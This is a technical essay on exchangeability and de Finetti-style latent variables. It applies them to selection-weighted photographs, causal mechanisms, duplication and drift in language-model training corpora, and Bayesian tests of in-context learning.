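Let λ = 21 for photographs with grass from the first website and λ = 1 for all other photographs. If 30% of all chair photographs show grass, the odds of grass are 3 to 7. Multiplying them by 21 gives 9 to 1, or 90%, which matches the first website. The difference between the websites then comes entirely from selection. To undo the selection, the researcher can keep all of the first website's photographs without grass but only one in 21 of those with grass. About 14% of that website's photographs remain, and 30% of those show grass. Barber and colleagues use a more careful version of this procedure to extract an ordinary exchangeable sequence from a weighted one.

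A weighted version of de Finetti's theorem would make the samples independent given some underlying distribution, with each sample's probabilities adjusted by its own weight. Whether this holds depends on the weights. For samples with two possible values, it holds for every sequence with the given weights exactly when

Σ min(λᵢ(0), λᵢ(1)) / max(λᵢ(0), λᵢ(1)) = ∞.

If every sample has a ratio of 21 to 1, each term is 1/21 and the sum is infinite, so the theorem holds. It also holds if the i-th sample favours grass by a factor of i, because the terms are 1, ½, ⅓ and so on, and their sum is still infinite. If the factor is 2ⁱ, the sum is 1 and the theorem fails. Selection is then so strong that, with 30% grass in the underlying distribution, we would expect only about 1.4 photographs without grass in the whole infinite sequence. Almost every photograph after the first few shows grass whatever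 the underlying share is, so even the entire sequence isn't enough to determine that share.

The same condition matters for redundancy, because each of two endless batches reveals the underlying share on its own only if the sum is infinite within that batch. For other kinds of samples, Barber and colleagues prove a sufficient condition and a necessary one, and leave open whether the two are equivalent.

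The weights have to come from outside the data, because the photographs fix only the ratio of 21 between the two websites. The same photographs fit equally well with a world in which 90% of chair photographs show grass and the second website underrepresents them. The weights must also be positive, so a source may not completely exclude any kind of picture. If a website never shows a chair lying on its side, reweighting its photographs cannot provide information about such chairs.

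### Separate latents for cause and mechanism

Weights describe how sources differ but don't explain why. *Causal de Finetti* (Guo, Tóth and colleagues, 2022) splits the latent, based on the idea that the process that produces a cause is separate from the process by which the cause produces its effect.

Let each sample be a pair, where X is whether someone took the photograph outdoors and Y is whether grass is visible. Their theorem needs two conditions. The pairs must be infinitely exchangeable. And, for every n, the first n values of Y must be independent of the next value of X, given the first n values of X. Then there are two statistically independent latents, θ and ψ, such that

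P(x₁, y₁, …, x_N, y_N) = ∫∫ ∏ p(yₙ | xₙ, ψ) p(xₙ | θ) μ(dθ) ν(dψ).

Here θ is how often the photographers on a website work outdoors, and ψ is how likely grass is to be visible outdoors and indoors. Guo and colleagues illustrate the second condition with a hospital, where a patient's symptoms cause the doctor's diagnosis. Once you know a patient's symptoms, learning another patient's symptoms doesn't help you predict the first patient's diagnosis.

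Suppose grass is visible in 94% of the photographs taken outdoors and in 14% of those taken indoors, through a window. If the first website's photographers work outdoors 95% of the time and the second's 20%, grass is visible in 90% of the first website's photographs and 30% of the second's. The websites then differ in θ but share the same ψ. If half the photographs on a third website are taken outdoors, a researcher can predict that grass is visible in 54% of them without seeing any of their backgrounds.

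The split can also reveal which variable is the cause. Ordinary i.i.d. data cannot distinguish "X causes Y" from "Y causes X" without further assumptions, but data from many environments with different latents can. If X is the cause, the first sample's X is independent of the second sample's Y, given the second sample's X. If Y is the cause, a different independence holds. In simulations with only two samples from each environment, the method's accuracy approached 100% as the number of environments grew to 4,000. The researchers generated 10,000 environments for graphs of three variables and 100,000 for graphs of four.

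Photographs fit the theorem less well than the simulations did. Guo and colleagues prove it for variables with finitely many categories, and to identify causes they assume that no hidden variable affects both X and Y. A collector's taste could be such a variable, since someone who likes gardens might also like low camera angles that hide the lawn. How often they work outdoors would then be evidence about how often grass is visible outdoors, so θ and ψ would not be independent. The theorem also applies to variables that are already defined, such as "outdoors" and "grass", whereas a photograph consists of pixels. *Identifiable Exchangeable Mechanisms for Causal Structure and Representation Learning* (2024) extends the approach to learning the variables, and finds that this too is possible because the samples are exchangeable but not i.i.d.

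### A tiny share of foreign photographs

All these repairs assume that the researcher knows the sources. Even a very small share of samples from an unknown source can cause a large error in bits, because the error depends on how much information a rare event involves as well as on how rare it is. A compressed one-megabyte photograph has about 8 million bits. If one pair of batches in a million contains the same photograph by accident, this adds about 8 bits to the mediation error, twice the information that two batches of 1,000 coin flips share.

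The tiny mixtures problem is a version of this that affects two observers. Suppose Alice and Bob are each about to receive two image files of a million random-looking bits each. Alice is nearly certain the second file will be a copy of the first, and Bob is nearly certain the two will be unrelated. Each gives the other's view a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, or about one in 10¹⁵.

The Kullback-Leibler divergence between Alice's and Bob's predictions is only about 50 bits in either direction. Yet the whole content of the first file is an almost exact natural latent for Alice, and a constant is one for Bob. These latents differ by a million bits, and with larger files the difference could be arbitrarily large while the divergence stayed at 50 bits. So the theorem that lets Alice and Bob translate does not extend to observers whose predictions have a small but nonzero divergence.

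One reply is to require that a latent over a mixture remain natural when the weights of the mixture change. Proponents of natural latents have proved that such a latent is also approximately natural for each distribution in the mixture. Neither Alice's latent nor Bob's meets this requirement. With equal weights on the two views, the content of the first file has a redundancy error of about 500,000 bits, because half the time the second file doesn't reveal it. A constant has a mediation error of about the same size.

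A latent that equals the content of the files if they are copies, and is blank if they are not, does pass. Once it is known, the files share no further information. Either file alone determines it except for whether the other file is a copy, which is an uncertainty of at most 1 bit whatever the weights. Under Alice's probabilities this latent is almost always the content of the first file, and under Bob's it is almost always blank, so each loses almost nothing by adopting it. They will also soon agree in practice, since a single pair of identical files would convince Bob that Alice was right.

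For the chairs, a researcher could vary the proportions of the two websites and check which latents remain. This guards against a small share of foreign photographs, but it doesn't rule out grass as a latent, because the researcher can still estimate a shuffled set's share of grass from either half, whatever the proportions are. The researcher also has to list the possible sources beforehand, because they can't vary the proportion of a source they haven't thought of.

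## The text a language model is trained on

A language model learns to predict the next word of text that its developers gathered, mostly from the web. Developers usually shuffle the documents before training. Shuffling makes the documents in any file exchangeable, so the important question, as with photographs, is whether more text of the same sort could extend the file. The answer differs for words, documents, websites and years.

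The learner can also fail to treat exchangeable data as exchangeable. Training processes documents in sequence, and the resulting model can depend on their order even when that order is meaningless. The two failures weaken the argument for natural latents in different ways.

### Words

"The senator sued the newspaper" and "the newspaper sued the senator" contain the same words, so a model that treats words as exchangeable must give them the same probability. Topic models, which sort documents by subject, accept this loss. In the simplest version, which *Tensor decompositions for learning latent variable models* (2012) describes, each document has one topic, and its words are i.i.d. given that topic. By de Finetti's theorem, exchangeable words must be i.i.d. given some latent, and the model takes the latent to be the topic. The probability that a document's first three words are x₁, x₂ and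 x₃ is then

Σ w_h · μ_h(x₁) · μ_h(x₂) · μ_h(x₃),

where the sum runs over topics h, w_h is the share of documents on topic h, and μ_h(x) is the probability of the word x in those documents. Swapping the three words changes nothing.

Montemurro and Zanette (2011), in *Universal Entropy of Word Ordering Across Linguistic Families*, measured how much word order reduces the entropy of text. They used a method based on data compression to estimate the entropy of 7,077 texts in eight languages, and compared each text with a random one that had the same word frequencies. English has about 5.7 bits per word in its normal order and 9.2 in the random version, equivalent to guessing among about 52 and 590 equally likely words. The difference is 3.5 bits per word in English and between 3.3 and 3.9 in all eight languages, which include Chinese and Sumerian.

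The gap is a Kullback-Leibler divergence, effectively the mediation error per word when the latent is a document's own word frequencies. For a 500-word article, the total error is about 1,750 bits.

The topic comes closer to satisfying the redundancy condition, since either half of an article usually reveals it. Any variable that mediates between the halves must therefore determine the topic, along with everything else the halves share, such as people's names. *Deep de Finetti* (2023) uses de Finetti's theorem to explain why language models capture topics, but acknowledges that sequences of words are not exchangeable. It suggests that sentences within a paragraph might be partially exchangeable if, given the topic, each adds to the meaning independently. That is plausible for a page of customer reviews but not for a story or a proof, where sentences depend on earlier ones.

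### Documents that copy one another

Whole documents come closer to exchangeability, because most web pages make sense without the pages before and after them in a file. But many web pages are copies of others. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on an open language model, describes a pool of 38.7 billion English web documents, of which 67% were exact copies of others. Removing near-copies and repeated passages as well left 9.7 billion. *RefinedGAW* (Idahl, Astappiev and colleagues, 2026) found 111 million different texts among 786 million pages extracted from German university websites. Some of this repetition occurs because crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, visit the same page many times.

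The amount of copying also varies between communities of writers. *From Zero to Hero* (2026) applied the same filter to Armenian and Russian collections from one crawler. The filter removed 22.4% of the Armenian documents, many of them news articles, and only 0.9% of the Russian ones.

Suppose a file of 100,000 documents contains 10,000 independent documents, each repeated ten times. If 30% of them have some feature, the estimate of the true share has a standard error of about 0.46 percentage points, and the copies do not reduce it. A learner that treated all 100,000 documents as independent would calculate a standard error of 0.14 points, and its 95% intervals would contain the true share only about 46% of the time.

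Copies also change which latent is natural. Suppose a file contains ten copies of each of a million different 500-word articles, and it is shuffled and divided into random halves. An article appears in both halves unless all ten copies land in the same one, which happens about once in 500 cases. If each word contains one bit that general knowledge of English can't supply, the halves share about 500 million bits of detail about particular articles, so the general facts about English are a very poor mediator.

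A complete list of the articles does far better. Its redundancy error is about 0.5 million bits, because each half lacks roughly one article in a thousand. Its mediation error is about 2.7 million bits, because, as with the coin's total, subtracting one half's count from the total gives the other's. Both errors are below 1% of the information the halves share. Without copies, the same list fails badly, as it did for the shuffled file of images. With enough copies, the text of the corpus is itself an approximate natural latent, so a model that memorizes the text has learned a latent that approximately satisfies both conditions.

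Copying can preserve exchangeability. Draws from a Pólya urn are exchangeable even though each draw adds a copy of the drawn ball. The same could be true of an urn whose balls carried whole texts. Its directing distribution would give positive probability to the exact text of a popular software licence, so the latent would contain that licence word for word. On the real web, copies tend to appear close together in time or on related sites, so the texts are not exchangeable in their original order.

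### What counts as a copy

Removing duplicates restores some of the lost independence, but only for copies the filter recognizes. *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) finds that often only part of a document repeats, such as a navigation bar, a quotation or a piece of code. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) examined The Pile, a public training corpus, and found that one in ten passages that occur exactly 32 times also has more than 32 near-copies with slightly different wording. These near-copies can also contribute to memorization.

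Translations are harder still, because whether they count as copies depends on the learner. In *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) compared documents' gradients, the directions in which they would move a model's parameters during training. In small models, the gradients of a document and its translation were no more alike than those of unrelated documents, or even less alike. In more capable models, they were clearly more alike.

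Their formula turns this into an effective sample size. If training uses n documents drawn at random from K distinct meanings, the number of independent documents they are worth is about

n_eff = n / (1 + ρ(n − 1)/K),

where ρ runs from 0, if documents with the same meaning have unrelated gradients, to 1, if their gradients are identical. With n = 10K, the result is about 0.9K when ρ is 1 and 5K when ρ is 0.1. So the same corpus can contain five times as much independent evidence for a weak model as for a strong one. This is awkward for the theorem about Alice and Bob, which assumes that they agree on what the observed parts are and how probable they are.

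Kazdan and colleagues tested the effect of repetition by training models of 34 to 344 million parameters on pools of 100,000 to 100 million documents. Limited pools did little harm to the smaller models, but the harm grew quickly with scale. The models were too small to recognize shared meaning, so the runs used exact repeats in place of translations and paraphrases, and probably overstate their effect.

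Developers also disagree about how many copies to keep. *Olmo 3* cites earlier evidence that widely copied documents tend to be of higher quality, whereas *FineWeb2* (2025) found that the most heavily copied ones are generally worse. Both projects remove duplicates and then repeat selected documents. Olmo 3's final mixture has about 4.5 times as many tokens (words or pieces of words) from mathematical web pages as the deduplicated pool had. The developers chose the proportions by training many small models on different mixtures and predicting which mixture would give the best test scores. A figure such as "7% of text is code" therefore describes the mixture the developers chose, much as "60% of chair photographs show grass" described how a researcher had pooled two websites.

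### Websites and authors

Pages by the same author or on the same site resemble one another without being copies. If each site supplies m pages, and two pages from one site have a correlation r on some feature, then n pages are worth

n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent ones. Ten exact copies have m = 10 and r = 1, which divides the evidence by ten. So does a site with 181 pages whose correlation is only 0.05.

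Large sites make this worse. In the German university corpus, ten domains supply 36% of the tokens from web pages, and in the Armenian corpus one news outlet supplies 17% of the documents. Partial exchangeability, with a latent variable for each site, fits such data better, as it did for the chair photographs.

Some training methods use the site latent. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) puts the site's name in front of each document for the first 90% of training. The last 10% uses plain documents, because a model trained only with the names does worse on documents that lack them. In *Beyond URLs* (2025), a model trained with fine-grained labels needed 60 billion tokens to match the performance that ordinary training reached in 100 billion, while coarse labels made no noticeable difference. The speed-up suggests that models otherwise spend part of their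 training learning to infer what kind of source a document comes from.

### Drift over time

Text from different years is not exchangeable. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, examined three training corpora that start in 2013 and end between 2022 and 2025. Documents grew longer and more compressible, and the mix of subjects and parts of speech moved steadily away from the 2013 mix. The drift within one corpus can be as large as the difference between two corpora. Some of the drift comes from changes in how the text was collected. The sharpest change in subjects came in 2017, when Common Crawl, the archive behind all three corpora, widened its coverage and the number of different websites doubled or tripled.

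A separate model of 411 million parameters was trained on each year's text and tested on every other year's. If years were exchangeable, a model trained on 2014 would predict 2020's text as well as a model trained on 2020 does. Instead, the loss (prediction error) grew smoothly with the distance between the years. It grew faster for later text than for earlier text, and a deployed model always has to predict later text.

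A second test concerns benchmark scores. If yearly scores were exchangeable, knowing which past score was the latest would not help a forecaster, so the average of all past years would be a sensible forecast. Thomas and colleagues scored 19 models on 12 datasets of dated questions. Forecasts based on only the most recent year had an average error about a third lower than forecasts based on the average of all past years.

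A researcher can add more websites to find out what they have in common, but can't collect text from next year. This matters for natural latents because a latent that is redundant across text from 2013 to 2025 may no longer hold in 2026, just as "grue" stops describing newly examined emeralds after the date in its definition.

### Pages written by models

One recent source of drift is text written by language models. Visokay, Pan and colleagues sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots between January 2019 and August 2026 for *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026). They ran detectors of machine-written text on the pages and corrected for the detectors' mistakes using labelled texts and pages from before 2022. By August 2026, about 24% of pages contained text that a model had written or edited. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early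 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

The share also differs between sites. It is 33% for pages only in English and 17% for pages with no English, and about 30% on .com sites and 6% on .edu and .gov sites. These are percentages of pages, and filtering may change the proportion that reaches a training corpus. But Thomas and colleagues found the same pattern in two filtered corpora, where a detector's estimates stayed flat until ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and then rose sharply.

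A page written by a model depends on the earlier pages that trained it. In the simplest case, the model reproduces every feature of its training text at its current rate. This is the Pólya urn again, starting with one ball for each original page. If 300,000 of a million original pages have some feature, the long-run share typically ends up within about 0.05 percentage points of 30%, however many pages models add. The sequence remains exchangeable, but a billion model-written pages provide no more evidence about the world than the original million.

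Real models also write differently from their training text. Suppose 2% of human pages contain some phrase, and each generation of models uses it three times as often as the text it learned from. If models always write 24% of the web, the share of pages with the phrase settles at about 5.4%. Any large batch of pages is then enough to estimate this share, so it is part of a natural latent over web text, although it is mostly an effect of training.

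Machine-written text also seems less varied. Kazdan and colleagues measured how close in meaning each document was to its nearest neighbour as a corpus grew. Near-duplicates began to multiply faster than expected in both filtered web text and fully machine-written text, but the machine-written corpus reached that point at about a tenth of the size.

This feedback weakens one argument for natural abstractions, which is that separately trained models converge because they learn from the same world. Models that learn from each other's output would converge even on habits that have no basis outside the text. But many pages in the 24% are human drafts that a model edited, and those can still add new information.

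### Order of training

A learner treats samples as exchangeable if its final predictions depend on which samples it saw but not on their order. Bayesian inference with exchangeable beliefs has this property, but gradient descent, the usual method for training a neural network, generally doesn't.

A coin is enough to show why. Let θ be an estimate of the coin's bias, starting at 0.5. After each flip x, which is 1 for heads and 0 for tails, gradient descent on the squared error moves the estimate part of the way towards the result:

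θ ← θ + η(x − θ).

With a step size η of 0.1, five heads followed by five tails give an estimate of 0.42, and five tails followed by five heads give 0.58. The urn's rule gives 0.5 for both. If the step size at the nth flip is instead 1/(n + 2), the estimate after n flips with s heads is exactly (s + 1)/(n + 2). This is the urn's rule, so the order no longer matters.

Choosing the step size is not enough for a neural network, because each document changes the gradient that the next one produces. Training on document A and then B differs from training on B and then A by approximately

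η²(H_B g_A − H_A g_B),

where g is a document's gradient and H is the matrix that describes how that gradient changes as the parameters move. LeDoux (2026), in *The Order Is The Message*, recounts this well-known effect and notes that with random shuffling, such differences point in random directions and largely cancel over many steps.

Favouring recent samples is a mistake with exchangeable data, but it can be right when the data drift. The fixed-step rule for the coin is a standard forecasting method called simple exponential smoothing. In tests by Thomas and colleagues, it was one of the methods that beat using the latest score alone at monthly resolution. The rule helps only if the samples arrive in order of date, because in a shuffled corpus the last document seen in training may be ten years old.

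Zhao and Zhu (2026), in *Specialists Learn Faster*, trained models on the same invented records in either chronological or shuffled order. The records described 25,000 people whose jobs and other details changed between 2000 and 2024. The chronological models were accurate about the period they had just been trained on but forgot earlier years, even when each record stated its year, while the shuffled models answered well for every year. However, the chronological models needed 27% to 58% fewer training steps to learn a new fact, and this reduction grew with model size.

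Gentler changes of order have had mixed effects. *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025) found that documents sorted by difficulty trained a better model than the same documents shuffled. *Influence-driven Curriculum Learning for Pre-training on Limited Data* (2025) reports gains over random order, on small datasets, of up to 12.4 percentage points for one type of model and 4.6 for another. In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026), the differences in training stability between random and sorted orders shrank as models got larger. Sorting by difficulty also changed which sources the models were trained on at each stage, so that experiment could not separate the effect of difficulty from the effect of source.

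### Traces of when a model learned something

Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (*Fresh in memory*, 2025) tested whether a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, reveal when it learned something. They further trained Llama-3.2-1B, an already trained language model, on questions and answers about 16,000 famous people, replacing each name with a random string so that the model could not use what it had learned about them before. They divided the people into six groups and trained on one group at a time. The groups were otherwise similar, so an exchangeable learner would have no basis for treating them differently.

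Afterwards they asked the model a question about each person that it had not seen in training, and averaged the activations for each group. The six averages lay in training order along one direction in activation space. A linear probe trained on the activations distinguished people in the first group from people in the last with over 90% accuracy, including people left out of the probe's training. Its accuracy was about 80% in a version with more natural names and more varied wording. In a version with two groups, they trained the model to identify which group a name came from, and it was right 80% of the time on names left out of that extra training.

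Training again on an earlier group moved that group to the "most recent" end of the line, so the direction mostly tracks the latest exposure. Extra training on a group also pushed it towards that end, so the direction doesn't track timing alone. The researchers then trained on all six groups mixed together for 30 more passes. The probe's accuracy fell to about 63% but stayed above the 50% that guessing would give. When they mixed the groups from the start, accuracy was 50%, as expected.

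Most of the trace remained after activation size and the model's confidence were balanced between groups, so it does not seem to come from simple differences in either. The trace is much weaker for individual training examples. When both stages covered the same people but used different questions about them, probes identified a question's stage only about 60% of the time, and further mixed training erased this signal. All the experiments used models of at most 8 billion parameters and trained them on a narrow kind of data after their main training. They don't show that a model trained from scratch on shuffled text keeps such a record, or that models use it when answering ordinary questions.

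A record of training order doesn't by itself undermine the natural-latent argument, because a mediator may contain extra information. The order in which a model saw the documents in a shuffled corpus can't be inferred from the documents, so it can't be part of a natural latent over them. But if order changes a model's predictions, as it did for Zhao and Zhu's chronological models, two models that saw the same text in different orders would assign different probabilities to new text. The guarantee of translation between their latents would then no longer apply.

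Failures in the data are harder to avoid because they affect even a perfect learner. Copied text, the habits of particular websites and phrases produced by language models can all meet the mediation and redundancy conditions in the corpus, so a learner that found the natural latent exactly would find them too. Training two models on the same documents in different random orders would measure how much of any disagreement comes from the learner. Applying the test suggested for photographs to models trained on different websites would then show how much more disagreement the data add.

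## Examples placed in a language model's prompt

Researchers can control every word of a prompt, the text a language model reads before it responds, but not most of the text the model learns from. A prompt can hold fifty flips of one coin or fifty reviews by one film critic, in any order. Language models adapt to such examples without changing their parameters, which is called in-context learning. For instance, after reading "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", GPT-3 completes "Marie Curie was" with "Polish".

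If the examples are exchangeable, de Finetti's theorem determines the form of ideal predictions, and a researcher can compare a model's predictions with that form. *Exchangeable Sequence Models Quantify Uncertainty Over Latent Concepts* (2024) applies the theorem to documents or question-answer pairs, not to the words inside them.

### Predicting the next sample

Dividing de Finetti's formula for n + 1 samples by the same formula for n gives the probability of the next sample:

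P(xₙ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₙ) = ∫ P(xₙ₊₁ | θ) μ(dθ | x₁, …, xₙ).

Here θ is a possible directing distribution, and μ(dθ | x₁, …, xₙ) is the mixing distribution after updating on the first n samples by Bayes' rule. In the example of the bag of two coins, seeing one head raises the probability that the coin is the 90% one from 0.5 to 0.9. The chance of a second head is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

Training a model to predict the next word pushes it towards these probabilities, because no others give a lower average loss. A model that predicted perfectly would match them whatever computation it used. Its predictions would also determine the mixing distribution, since multiplying them gives the probability of every sequence, and only one mixing distribution fits those probabilities. Such a model would therefore behave as if it had inferred the directing distribution, but it need not contain a variable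 for it. For example, a Pólya urn makes ideal predictions for a coin of unknown bias just by adding a ball of the drawn colour after each draw.

### What the network has to keep

A perfect predictor needs only a summary that predicts the next sample as well as the full list of samples does. *What Should Embeddings Embed?* (Zhang, Li and Griffiths, 2024) calls such a summary predictively sufficient. The paper splits a network into a part that turns the samples into activations and a part that turns the activations into a prediction. If the samples are exchangeable and the network predicts perfectly for every number of samples, the activations must be a sufficient summary, meaning that they contain everything the samples reveal about the directing distribution.

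For a coin, the number of heads and the number of flips are enough to predict later flips, because de Finetti's formula depends on nothing else. A list of 100 flips takes 100 bits to store, but the number of heads has only 101 possible values and takes 6.7 bits. The number of flips is needed too, because it determines how much a new flip changes the prediction. Under the urn's rule, one head in two flips and 50 heads in 100 both give a prediction of ½, but one more head raises the first prediction to 0.6 and the second only to 0.505.

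Zhang and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on sequences drawn from normal, coin-flip and exponential distributions with unknown parameters. A linear probe could recover the sufficient statistics from the activations, even for sequences whose parameters came from a different range than in training. The activations had 128 numbers, enough to store a short sequence, so the researchers checked whether the network had memorized the samples. After ten samples, a probe recovered the tenth almost perfectly but the other nine only roughly, so the network had mostly kept the sufficient statistics.

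### Inferring a concept

Xie, Liang and colleagues proposed in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021) that real language models do something similar. They assumed that each training document has a hidden "concept", such as the usual pattern of a short biography, which runs from name to nationality to occupation. A model has to infer the concept to predict the rest of the document. Given a prompt of names and nationalities, it can infer the concept the examples share.

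A prompt made of examples doesn't read like an ordinary document. It may put "Mahatma Gandhi" right after "German", which a biography rarely does. Xie and colleagues proved that predictions still become optimal as the number of examples grows, if each example gives more evidence for the right concept than the unusual transitions between examples give against it.

One test of the idea used about ten million words of artificial text generated from five concepts. Accuracy improved with more examples in the prompt and with longer ones. When the training text came from only one concept, adding examples didn't help. Prompts based on concepts absent from training also failed, as one would expect if the model were doing inference over a mixing distribution that gives those concepts no probability.

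Xie and colleagues took ten sets of four examples and tried all 24 orderings of each set. The model's accuracy differed by 10–40% between orderings of the same four examples, so its predictions depended on their order, which they would not if the examples were exchangeable under the model.

### Reading topics from activations

*Deep de Finetti* looked for the latent variable in a transformer's activations. In the artificial version of the experiment, each of 10,000 documents had 100 words drawn from its own mixture of five topics, so the words were exchangeable by construction. A small transformer learned to predict the words, and a linear probe then estimated each document's topic mixture from the activations. When most documents leaned towards one or two topics, the probe identified the main topic correctly 83% of the time. A topic model of the same form as the one that generated the text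 was correct 87% of the time.

A probe can succeed even when the network contributes little. A simple table of word representations, trained together with its probe, reached 86%. To test whether the transformer mattered, the researchers trained five transformers on text from five different topic models and tried to read all five kinds of topic from each. The probes worked well only when the transformer had been trained on text with the same topics, so their success depended partly on what the transformer had learned.

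Real text has no true topic mixture to compare with, so the researchers used the topics that a standard topic model assigned to each document. On Wikipedia articles with 20 topics, a probe on GPT-2 Large agreed with the topic model 88.5% of the time. A probe on a smaller GPT-2 with random, untrained parameters agreed 58% of the time, which means that much of the topic information can be read from the words themselves.

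### The martingale test

A probe shows what information a network contains, while another kind of test uses only the network's predictions. The predictions of any learner with exchangeable beliefs form a martingale, meaning that their expected future value equals their present value. For example, if seven of ten flips are heads, the urn's rule gives a ⅔ chance that the next is heads. The prediction rises to 9/13 if the next flip is heads and falls to 8/13 if it is tails. The average of these, weighted by their chances, is ⅔ × 9/13 + ⅓ × 8/13 = ⅔, the same as the current prediction.

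When a language model generates the next flips itself, its prediction should stay the same on average. If the average drifts, the model is using its own guesses as new evidence, which Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) call "introspective hallucinations" in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* They give the example of a company that has results for 50 of the 100 patients in a drug trial and uses a model to fill in the rest. If the predictions drift, patient 51 and patient 100 get different forecasts even though nothing distinguishes them. No mixing distribution can produce such forecasts, so the model's predictions for the patients have no de Finetti latent.

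Falck and colleagues tested six models, including Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In the coin experiment, the prompt held 50 flips and the model generated 25 or 100 more. The researchers checked whether the results fell within the 95% range for a Bayesian learner with a uniform mixing distribution. With 25 flips they mostly did, with GPT-4 as the main exception. Violations were much more common with 100 flips. Most models also failed with numbers from a normal distribution, as did both models tested on written records of symptoms and disease.

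Some drift over long continuations is unsurprising. If a model has a 1% chance of losing track of the task at each step, it loses track in 22% of 25-step continuations and 63% of 100-step ones. Falck and colleagues therefore concentrated on short continuations and removed outliers. They concluded that in-context learning in these models was not Bayesian.

*Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?* (2026) extends the test to transformers that choose among actions with uncertain rewards. The paper tests whether the probability of each action stays the same on average after the transformer generates its own future.

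### Older flips count for less

A model can also pass the martingale test and still not treat the flips as exchangeable. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) examined how several open models update on coin flips. Before seeing any flips, every model favoured heads. Models without instruction training gave heads a probability of about 60–80% even when the prompt stated a different bias. Flips in the prompt influenced the models more than a stated bias did. Three flips reduced the error considerably, but 100 did not remove it completely.

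Part of such a preference could be for a word or letter, unrelated to coins. *BayesBench* (2026) controls for this by having the model answer A or B and swapping which letter stands for heads.

Gupta and colleagues then compared the models' predictions with a rule that keeps one weight for heads and one for tails. After each flip, the rule multiplies both weights by a number γ and adds 1 to the weight for the result. Its predicted chance of heads is the heads weight divided by the total weight. With γ = 1, this is the urn's rule. A γ slightly below 1 matched the models' predictions better, so older flips counted for less. Discounting was useful in this test because the coin's bias changed halfway through.

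The martingale test can't detect discounting. The discounting rule makes each new prediction a weighted average of the old prediction and the latest result. If the model generates that result from its own prediction, the result's expected value equals the old prediction, so the prediction doesn't drift on average for any value of γ. But the order of the results still matters, as it did for gradient descent with a fixed step.

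Discounting also limits how much a model can learn. With γ = 0.95, the total weight never grows much beyond 20, so the estimate for a nearly fair coin has a typical error of about 8 percentage points, no matter how many flips the prompt contains.

For coin flips, the martingale test and a test of order are together enough to check exchangeability. The chance that the first of the next two flips is heads is the probability of heads-heads plus that of heads-tails. For the second flip, it is the probability of heads-heads plus that of tails-heads. If the two chances are equal, heads-tails and tails-heads are equally probable. If later predictions also don't depend on the order of earlier flips, swapping two neighbouring flips doesn't change the probability of the whole sequence. Any reordering is a series of such swaps, so the sequence is exchangeable.

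### Answering the same question repeatedly

In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran the martingale test on a more ordinary task. They had Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row, adding each answer to the prompt before the next. In their example, the average probabilities drifted for about the first five answers and then settled. Settling is necessary for the martingale property but doesn't establish it.

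Two methods reduced the drift. One is to start the prompt with a few answers that the model gave independently. The other is to train the model so that its early predictions match its later ones. On a set of commonsense questions, averaging Llama's repeated answers without these starting answers gave 50% accuracy, compared with 78% for asking the question once. Five starting answers brought accuracy back to 78%, but they also raised miscalibration, measured as the gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy, from 0.13 to 0.20.

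The latent in this experiment is the model's own distribution over answers, so a model that passes has consistent beliefs but not necessarily correct ones. Training a model to pass also weakens the test as evidence, because passing no longer shows that the model inferred anything from samples.

### Bayesian on average over orderings

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that models violate exchangeability but ask how much this costs. For a given set of examples, let b be the ideal Bayesian prediction, q_g the model's prediction when it reads the examples in order g, and q̄ the average of q_g over orderings. Then

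average of D(b ‖ q_g) = D(b ‖ q̄) + J,

where J is never negative and is zero if the order has no effect on the prediction. The model's error therefore splits into the error of its average prediction and a cost of reading the examples in one particular order.

After five heads and five tails, the fixed-step rule for learning a coin's bias estimates 0.42 or 0.58, depending on the order. These estimates average to the ideal 0.5, so D(b ‖ q̄), the error left after averaging over orders, is zero. Each estimate alone diverges from the ideal by about 0.02 bits, all of it due to order.

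Chlon and colleagues measured similar gaps in real models. After 256 flips, predictions from one ordering were 0.020 bits from the ideal for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.011 bits for the 14-billion-parameter version. Averaging predictions over orderings reduced these gaps to about 0.002 and 0.001 bits.

A long prompt can't show whether a model is Bayesian, because after many examples the ideal Bayesian prediction is almost the same as the observed frequency. The two differ most after a few examples. The table gives the distance in bits between Qwen2.5-7B's average prediction and each of them.

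| Examples in the prompt | Coin: from Bayesian prediction | Coin: from observed frequency | Four outcomes: from Bayesian prediction | Four outcomes: from observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.011 | 0.145 | 0.116 | 0.878 |
| 16 | 0.015 | 0.022 | 0.050 | 0.134 |
| 64 | 0.009 | 0.011 | 0.015 | 0.020 |
| 256 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.005 | 0.006 |

After four examples, the model is much closer to the Bayesian prediction, mainly because it doesn't treat unseen outcomes as almost impossible.

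A model normally reads each prompt in one order, so nobody normally uses the average over orderings as a predictor. An average loss of 0.020 bits also permits sizeable effects. Chlon and colleagues prove a bound under which the probability of heads can then differ by as much as 17 percentage points (root mean square) between two random orderings. The effect is small on some tasks. In a test of general knowledge with 1,200 questions and eight worked examples in each prompt, the probability of the correct answer had a standard deviation of only 1.6 percentage points across orderings.

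The same researchers also looked for the summary that Zhang and colleagues predicted. A linear probe recovered the numbers of heads and flips from both Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with an R² of 0.9998, where 1 is a perfect fit. To test whether the model uses this information, they copied the relevant part of the activations from one prompt into another with a different count. In one layer, this restored 88% of the difference between the two predictions, while copying a random part of the same size restored none.

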